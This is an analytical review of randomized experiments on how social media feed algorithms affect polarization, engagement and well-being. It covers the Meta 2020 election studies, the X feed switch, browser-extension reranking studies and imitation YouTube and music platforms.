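In 2020, more than 25 academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments around the US presidential election. Meta covered the research costs and handled the users' data, but did not pay the academics or have the right to approve their findings (Savchuk, 2023, *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*). The team recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds and surveyed them five times between August and December. The first results appeared in July 2023.

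Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months while a control group kept the usual algorithm. People found the chronological feed less engaging. They spent about a fifth less time on the platform each day, judging by figures in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

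On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two thirds. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports on a second three-month experiment, which removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about the news by the end, but their opinions didn't detectably change.

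Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether "echo chambers" make people more extreme in a study of 23,377 people. They used Meta's estimates of users' politics to identify friends, groups and pages that shared each participant's leaning, then ranked all content from those sources lower in the treated group's feeds. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the difference, while sources with the opposite leaning supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7% for the control group.

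None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. The measures included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

The change in political content may have been small. On a typical day, treated participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, while the control group saw 143. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If the same share of the 51 missing posts was political, treated participants saw three or four fewer political posts a day from like-minded sources. They could also still get political content from television and friends.

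People were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see. Scarcity may have made them keener on such posts, or the few that still reached them after Facebook pushed those posts down the feed may have been the most appealing. As with the watch rate for combat clips, a higher engagement rate doesn't show that anyone's taste changed.

Another experiment from the same election had a similar result. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting about 70% of posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had seen little from those sources to begin with.

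### A control group whose feed changed

During these experiments, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. The control group's algorithm in the chronological-feed experiment therefore changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

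They used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been about half as large. This estimate is rough because the measures didn't cover the whole experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and other events may have contributed to the fall.

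The original authors published a response in *Science*. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had publicly disclosed the change to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. The original paper had also warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Neil Malhotra, one of its lead authors, told Savchuk in 2023 that the findings applied only to the algorithms of autumn 2020.

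That warning is fair, but it wouldn't have told readers that the algorithm had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* similarly objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, though researchers now often register their plans before an experiment begins.

The criticism is mostly about what people saw. The two groups still ended up with similar attitudes, but the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had made unusually cautious. It can't show whether Facebook's normal algorithm would have produced the same result.

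### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who already had an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also included people who weren't using one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

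The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They assigned the feeds at random, so about half of the people who started on each feed had to switch. Participants earned a small payment for staying on their assigned feed and completing the final survey. In total, 4,965 people finished the study, after an average of seven weeks. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on their assigned feed.

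Here are some of the results, including views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for sharing Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
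| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Republican priorities here are issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching to the algorithm raised the first three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points before rounding. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the Zelensky figure runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out a chance result. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization.

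Three of the four groups in the table gave similar answers to the political questions, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. We would expect this pattern if seven weeks with the algorithm were enough to produce its full effect, and the effect lasted after people switched it off. But people chose their starting feeds themselves, so those who started on different feeds may differ for other reasons.

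### Is the asymmetry real?

One effect was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but this alone doesn't show that they differ in size. For example, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD, which was significant, and switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which wasn't. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference in size at 0.09 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.21, so the two effects could well be the same size.

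The evidence of a difference is stronger for political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues include formal tests of symmetry in their supplementary material, but the main results allow an approximate test. If switching the algorithm on and switching it off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.24, which supports an asymmetry for the index as a whole. The asymmetry is less clear for some of the questions. On the Trump investigations, for example, the effects add up to 4.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 10.

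The difference in group sizes doesn't explain the result. The study measured the effect of switching the algorithm off more precisely than the effect of switching it on, because 3,759 participants started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological feed. The estimate for switching it off is compatible with a liberal shift of at most about 0.03 SD.

A more serious concern is that the people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to do without it. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white or have a degree, and more likely to use X for hard news. The results held up when the researchers gave extra weight to chronological users who resembled algorithmic users, and vice versa.

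They also used people's recorded characteristics to predict which feed they would have chosen. People predicted to choose the chronological feed didn't respond differently from everyone else, so age, education and the other recorded characteristics probably don't account for the asymmetry.

Unrecorded traits might explain why switching the algorithm on changed users' views but switching it off did not. The researchers mention autonomy and a desire for control as examples. Someone who chooses a chronological feed may also react unusually strongly when an algorithm fills her feed with unfamiliar accounts. If most other users barely respond to the algorithm, switching it off would have no effect on them because it had never changed their views.

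Many of the chronological users had probably used the algorithm before turning it off, since it was X's default. If its effects always lasted, these users should already have shown them before the experiment, unless the algorithm or the accounts it promoted had changed since. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the team had not expected effects in only one direction, which is another reason to repeat the experiment.

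X could largely remove self-selection by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join, then making a random half of each group switch feeds a year later. People would still bring opinions and habits from elsewhere, but they wouldn't have chosen their starting feed.

### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. X's algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, so they can discover new ones. The browser extension captured the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones. For news organizations, the figures were 11.3% and 26.7%.

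People who switched the algorithm on became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off continued to follow much the same kinds of accounts as those who left it on. One explanation is that users follow activists the algorithm shows them and keep seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed.

To isolate the effect of these new follows, the researchers looked at the chronological feed of every participant who ran the extension, including those who had been using the algorithmic one. The algorithm can't insert posts there, so a difference between groups must come from the accounts people follow. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Only 599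 participants ran the extension at the end of the study, but there was no such difference between the groups before the study began.

This is good evidence that a few weeks with the algorithm can change what people see after they turn it off. It doesn't show that the new follows changed their opinions. The researchers randomized feeds, not follows, so some people may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. The new follows also seem too few to explain the whole change in opinion. Switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in 100 to follow a conservative account, but about 7 more in 100 to hold anti-Zelensky views. Both figures are uncertain, but posts from accounts that people never followed probably had some effect too.

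The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. The claim that the effects last combines results from two groups, one that started using the algorithm and one that stopped, possibly after years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that we don't know whether the effect would fade or grow over a longer period.

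### A changed opinion or a changed supply

Even if the explanation is right, it's unclear why the change in opinion persists. Suppose a woman starts using the algorithmic feed in July, follows an activist who criticizes Zelensky, and comes to share the activist's view by September. She goes back to the chronological feed and still dislikes Zelensky the following March. The activist may have persuaded her for good, or she may keep her opinion only because she sees his posts about the war every morning, in which case it would fade if she stopped seeing them.

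Researchers could test this by moving people back to a chronological feed and, for a random half of them, hiding the accounts they had followed during the experiment. If opinions faded only in that half, seeing posts from those accounts was sustaining the opinions. If opinions lasted equally in both halves, people had probably been persuaded.

This supply is stored in the user's own list of follows, not in system memory, so deleting the recommender's record of her past behaviour would not remove it.

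New follows aren't clear evidence of a new taste either, because the algorithm showed people more activists and so gave them more chances to act on any preference they already had. Comparing which accounts each group chooses from the same list of unfamiliar ones would help to settle whether their tastes had changed.

### Why switching off can miss an earlier effect

When researchers switch off an algorithm that people have used for years, they compare a few more months with it to a few months without it, so they don't measure the effect of using it for years.

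Suppose two women each rate the other party 30 out of 100 in September 2020. The first would have rated it 40 if she had never used Facebook's algorithm, while the second would have rated it 30 anyway. Both switch to a chronological feed, and three months later both still rate the other party 30. The experiment correctly finds that switching off the algorithm had no effect on either of them, but it can't detect that the algorithm had already lowered the first woman's rating by 10 points.

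We would see a null result from switching off the algorithm if it had never mattered, so the result isn't evidence of an earlier effect. It does show that changing the ranking for three months in late 2020 wasn't a quick way to reduce polarization. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. They found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but even people who joined later may have used it for years before the experiment. They also point out that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarization even if showing them less doesn't reduce it. For ethical reasons, they didn't test this.

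A chronological feed also preserves much of the effect of earlier recommendations. In a letter to *Science*, Messing noted that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize people's networks on the platform. The chronological feed in the Meta experiment still drew on those networks, much like the one in the simulation of 100 accounts described earlier.

Experiments in which people leave Facebook altogether have found some political effects, including lower polarization in 2018. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this could be because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow, while a chronological feed doesn't. But leaving also changes how people spend their time, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

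The results from X and Meta are compatible. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect on either platform. Even switching X's algorithm on didn't detectably change affective polarization, although another experiment did change it by moving hostile posts up or down within X's feed. The platforms also differed. In 2023, X's algorithm regularly added posts from accounts users didn't follow, whereas Nyhan and colleagues describe feeds as typically limited to accounts users already follow. X's algorithm may therefore have had more opportunity to change whom people followed.

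### Randomizing whom people follow

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that changed people's sources on Facebook directly. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American users and randomly divided them into three groups. At the end of a survey, he offered one group subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and another group subscriptions to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. People subscribed by clicking Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button. The control group received no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe and sent no reminders.

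Among people offered outlets on their own side, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets on the other side. People then visited the websites of the outlets they were offered, even when they disagreed with the outlets' politics. Over the next two weeks, the average slant of the news sites visited by the group offered liberal outlets and the group offered conservative outlets differed by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy measured these visits in 1,835 people who had installed a browser extension, which recorded only their activity on a computer.

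About two months after the offer, people who were offered outlets from the other side scored 0.03 SD lower on an index of affective polarization than people who were offered outlets from their own side. This intention-to-treat effect includes people who ignored the offer. For those who subscribed, Levy estimates an effect of 0.06 SD, or about 1 point on the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. By comparison, that gap grew by 4 to 11 points among Americans from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included.

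Only 49% of the control group and 46% of each group that received an offer completed the final survey, and this difference could make comparisons with the control group misleading. Levy's main comparison avoids much of this problem because it is between two groups that were equally likely to finish, people offered their own side's outlets and people offered the other side's. The people who dropped out of one group could still have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

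The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on opinions about issues and political figures. The pattern on X was the reverse: opinions changed but feelings towards the parties didn't. Part of the difference may be statistical, because Levy had 17,635 people in his final survey and could detect very small effects, while the X experiment couldn't rule out an effect of 0.03 SD on its combined measure of partisanship and polarization. The content also differed, since Levy's participants subscribed to established news outlets, while people on X saw more posts from activists and fewer from news organizations.

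Following a source doesn't guarantee that its posts will appear in the feed. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets they had just subscribed to when those outlets opposed their political views. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a more recent field experiment, found that nudges to follow new accounts failed to change the networks of people who followed misinformation.

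Levy's results show that a single click can change the news someone gets and slightly change how they feel about the other party two months later. Participants who hadn't unsubscribed may still have been receiving the outlets' posts when they took the final survey, so we can't tell whether their warmer feelings would have lasted without those posts.

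## Experiments that rerank feeds through browser extensions

Levy and the team that studied X worked without the platforms' help, but they could only use options that Facebook and X already gave their users. With a browser extension, a small program added to a browser such as Chrome, researchers can test a ranking that no platform offers. They can also target one kind of post, such as insults, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

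### How an extension changes a feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds. When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers, which send back a batch of about 35. The extension intercepts this batch before the page displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server. There, a small, fast classifier picks out the political posts, and a language model, GPT-3.5, scores them. The server then reorders the posts and returns them, and the page displays them as if X had sent them in that order. This adds about three seconds when someone first opens the feed. The control group's posts also go through the server but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long.

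The server can also remove posts or add new ones. Researchers have to find the added posts themselves, because the extension receives only the posts the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues took theirs from other participants' feeds.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a simpler method. Their extension lets the page load and then hides certain posts, and the posts below move up to fill the gap. On Twitter, the extension took a median of 0.4 seconds to hide a post, and pages load many posts before the user scrolls to them, so most people wouldn't have noticed the change.

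Researchers can run these experiments without the platform's consent, but they can't change what people see in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. They therefore recruit people who often use a computer, and even those people see unaltered feeds on their phones. An extension also changes only participants' feeds, so their friends don't see different posts and creators have no reason to post anything different.

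The platform's recommender still records what participants click while they use the extension. A changed feed could therefore change the platform's estimate of a user's preferences, and that change would remain after she removed the extension. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no sign of this over six weeks. Their extension hid toxic posts from the treatment group. Before any posts were hidden, the content that platforms sent to this group had an average toxicity of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for the control group.

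### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. It lasted ten days, but the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. The final version appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

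The language model checked each political post for eight things:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- dismissal of facts that favour the other side

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. For example, a post that only expressed dislike of Republicans would score 1. If it also said that nobody should befriend them, that Democrats should never work with them in Congress, and that violence against them was justified, it would score 4. Before the feeds changed, posts like these made up about 11% of what participants saw.

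The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted an average of 11 hostile posts a day. It chose these from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
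|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100. The two effects measured the day after the study are only just statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2. They are more convincing together, because they come from separate experiments and go in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. By a rough calculation, the two effects differ by 4.6 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.6.

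A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an estimated effect as a 91% reduction. The inserted posts were among the most hostile available, so each may have had more influence than a typical hostile post. The intervals are also wide enough that one effect could be several times as large as the other.

The questions in the feed mostly captured immediate reactions, because they were about how people felt "at the moment" and appeared where a hostile post had been or would have been. In the experiment that reduced exposure, for example, a control participant would often have scrolled past a hostile post just before rating the other party. The survey on the day after the study is a better measure of attitudes. It showed no significant effect on how often people had felt angry or sad while reading social media that week, so the extra anger probably passed quickly. The change in warmth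 toward the other party lasted at least until the next day.

Guessing the study's purpose probably doesn't explain why participants rated the other party differently. About 74% reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made.

Researchers usually define affective polarization as the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the opposing party. The study measured changes only in feelings towards the opposing party. The published data include people's feelings towards their own party before the experiment but not afterwards, so we can't calculate how the gap changed.

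The experiment also didn't measure whether people's taste for hostile posts changed. Likes and reposts showed no significant change, but the groups were reacting to different posts, so this doesn't show whether their tastes stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effects last, but add that a platform could keep such a ranking running permanently, in which case the effects wouldn't need to outlast it.

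### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three through a competition and added two simpler ones. They randomly assigned each participant to one algorithm or to a control group. The main political outcome was an index that combined feeling-thermometer ratings of both parties with questions about how comfortable participants were having friends from each.

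| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal expressing doubts about immigration | −0.020 SD |
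| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value | −0.011 SD |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

On average, the rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points. That change isn't statistically significant by itself, since its interval runs from about −3.0 to 0.1.

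*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, compares the 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 points are all extra warmth towards the other party, while about half of the fall in polarization in the larger study came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If the 1.5 points split the same way, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 points. Neither half of the change was statistically significant on its own.

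Some of this could be chance. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, so even if the rankers had no effect, we would expect a false positive at the 5% level in roughly half of such studies. All five rankers' estimates point towards less polarization, which is reassuring, but less so than five independent results would be, because each ranker's users were compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more polarized, all five rankers would look effective.

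Before seeing the results, the researchers had planned to combine the rankers, which gave the study more statistical power. We can use the average to judge whether rankers like these tend to reduce polarization, but not whether any particular one works. Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had statistically significant effects, and the study was too small to show that they worked better than the other three.

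The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being or news knowledge, even for people whose ranker added news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. The decline was largest for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so people may like a feed less even if it improves feelings between the parties.

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Average active time was roughly 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day, respectively. The increase on X may be an error, because the published figures for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. One of the rankers, Diverse Approval, reduced active time on X by half a minute a day.

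These short times also help explain the small effects on polarization. The extension recorded about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites combined, while about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the experiment probably didn't rerank most of what they saw.

### Who stayed in the experiment

The sample included 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension. Stray and colleagues left out anyone who didn't keep it for at least a week or didn't complete the first survey.

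Excluding people who didn't keep the extension for a week doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the extension left everyone's feed unchanged for at least the first 14 days, so a ranker couldn't have driven them away. It does make the sample less typical of social media users, who might not tolerate an extension for a week. The estimated effect on polarization was almost the same when the researchers required two days or two weeks instead.

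Survey dropout is a more serious concern because most of it happened after the feeds had changed. The survey just before the November election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January, received 3,739. About 53% of the 9,386 participants answered at least one of the two. This rate was almost the same with and without a ranker, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. They could check this only for characteristics they had recorded, such as age and initial polarization.

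People had also used the rankers for only about three to four months by the January survey, since the rankers started between early September and late October. The −0.027 SD estimate combines the January and autumn surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them.

The experiment didn't test whether the effects of changing an algorithm are "permanent, and potentially compounding", as the team claims in its summary. The rankers were still running during the last survey, and the researchers started removing the extension in February without surveying people again.

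### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran their experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2022, with 742 people. The browser extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants, chosen at random, for six weeks. A classifier estimated what share of readers would call each item toxic, meaning so rude or disrespectful that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which was about 7% of the content the platforms sent.

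People used the platforms less as a result. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Time on Twitter did not change detectably. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a list of other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit.

People may click on a toxic post out of curiosity and still prefer not to see another, so their clicks don't show that they wanted the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment by the same researchers with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they weren't paid to do so. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read further posts like a neutral one.

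Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Participants may have become more civil, or they may only have had fewer insults to answer. Researchers could find out which by showing both groups the same provocative posts and comparing their replies.

In a later experiment on mental health, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit during the 2024 election campaign and again in 2025. Toxic content fell from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing. After six weeks, the people whose feeds were filtered had symptoms of anxiety and depression 0.15 SD worse than the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either was 12 percentage points higher.

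Hiding abuse had no detectable effect on how common people thought discrimination was or how generous they thought strangers were, although the researchers had expected that it might lead people to think better of others. The clearest change was in loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. That result comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added the question partway through the study. They suggest that even hostile posts make people feel that others are around and care about the same things.

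To check whether hiding posts was itself harmful, the researchers hid a similar share at random from half of the control group. This didn't worsen symptoms, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular.

The results still call for caution because the analysis covers only the 664 of 1,394 enrollees who completed the six-week survey and used the platforms with the extension. Hiding began as soon as people joined, so unlike in the five-ranker study, it could have affected who stayed long enough to be included in the analysis. However, the researchers found no difference in dropout between the groups.

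In the five-ranker study, the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker had almost no effect on well-being, and the confidence interval rules out a decline of more than about 0.05 SD. The ranker moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them, and the survey measured cheerfulness and energy, not symptoms. Those differences might explain why the smaller study found harm and this one didn't, but the smaller study may also have overestimated the harm.

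### What a survey after removal would add

Symptoms in the mental health study were still 0.13 SD worse in a second survey, twelve weeks after people joined. This would be evidence of a lasting change only if their feeds had gone back to normal by then. Otherwise, they may have felt worse because the posts were still missing.

The same problem affects the results on polarization. A survey some weeks after the reranking ended would show whether people's warmth towards the other party had depended on what they had just seen, as long as the two groups' feeds no longer differed because of new follows or data the recommender had stored during the experiment.

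If people kept an extension installed with the reranking turned off, it could record whether the groups' feeds still differed. It could also run a same-menu comparison inside the feed by showing everyone the same posts, including some hostile ones. If people who had spent weeks without hostile posts opened fewer of them than other people did, that would be evidence that their tastes had changed, which none of these experiments measured.

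Piccardi and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 2 to 2.5 points. If half of the effect faded within a month, such a follow-up would need about four times as many participants to detect the rest as reliably, or roughly 5,000 people who all answer the final survey.

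## Experiments on imitation platforms

Browser extensions leave the platform's own recommender running. Some researchers avoid this by building their own video site, news feed or music player. They choose every recommendation and record every item shown, including the ones people ignore. Users also start with no stored history or followed accounts on a new site, so neither can explain a difference between groups.

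Experiments on imitation platforms are less realistic because researchers usually pay strangers to use the site once, often for less than half an hour. Researchers also lose some control if participants can see each other's posts. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), which tested a purpose-built social network on 2,282 people, feeds diverged once users began interacting.

### A copy of YouTube

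Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, each participant watched up to five videos. The researchers picked the first video, and participants chose each later one from four that the site offered. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before skipping to the end, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. The videos were all about gun control in the first experiment and the minimum wage in the others.

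The researchers collected YouTube's non-personalized recommendations for each video, kept those on the same issue, and altered their political mix. In the "slanted" condition, three of the four recommendations shared the political leaning of the video the person had just watched, and one opposed it. In the "balanced" condition, two shared it and two opposed it.

The researchers had used a survey a week earlier to divide participants into thirds by their views on the issue. The most liberal third always started with a liberal video and the most conservative third with a conservative one. The researchers randomly gave people in the middle third one or the other.

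With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos an average of 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. These shifts aren't evidence of a change in taste, because someone who clicked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. After a liberal first video, she would have a 75% chance of picking another liberal one. Her chances on the next three choices would be about 63%, 56% and 53%, because whenever she picked a conservative video, the site would offer her three more conservative ones. The four chances average 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced condition.

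The moderates provide a better test of taste. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. The first video made no detectable difference when recommendations were balanced, which meant both groups always chose from two liberal and two conservative videos. The groups therefore had nearly the same choices, and one video apparently hadn't changed what they wanted to watch next. However, people may not always have known what they were choosing. In a separate test, participants could guess a video's leaning from the recommendation page more often than chance, but they found liberal gun-control videos particularly hard to recognize.

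### The effect on attitudes

Right after watching, people answered several questions about the issue, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most comparisons, the slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on this index, on trust in the media or on affective polarization. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved two groups toward the conservative end of the index: conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

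Liu and colleagues calculate that each of these experiments would detect a true effect of 0.02 to 0.04 about four times in five. In the first experiment, an effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

The researchers also point out that the starting video did affect moderates' attitudes when the recommendations were slanted. These estimated effects were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. The researchers say this makes them confident that they would have found an effect of the algorithm if there had been one.

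However, the algorithm had much less effect on what people watched than the starting video did. If people click at random, slanted recommendations add about half a video from one side over four choices. Starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one and then getting slanted recommendations adds about two conservative videos, including the first. If every video is equally persuasive, the algorithm's effect should be about a quarter of the starting video's. That would be half to three quarters of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect, so they could easily have missed it. The results are still good evidence that slanted recommendations don't radicalize most people in one sitting, but weaker evidence that the videos themselves don't persuade anyone.

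The fourth experiment tested for a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. The real recommendations that the researchers had collected didn't do this, and extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones. The researchers therefore made their own sequences of minimum-wage videos, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and gave participants no choice about what to watch. Moderates' views depended on which side's videos they saw, but showing increasingly extreme videos had no detectable effect on anyone. With 1,032 participants, this experiment was less able to detect small effects than the others.

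### Training the recommender on purpose

People may choose strategically to train a feed, for example by skipping a cooking video to avoid being shown many more. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with a music player they built. The 657 people in their analysis each used it for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike or skip songs. The player drew songs at random from the same collection regardless of what they did.

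Only the instructions differed. The researchers told half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no information about how the system learned.

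People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Since the groups had similar tastes and heard songs from the same collection, these differences must come from what people believed about the system.

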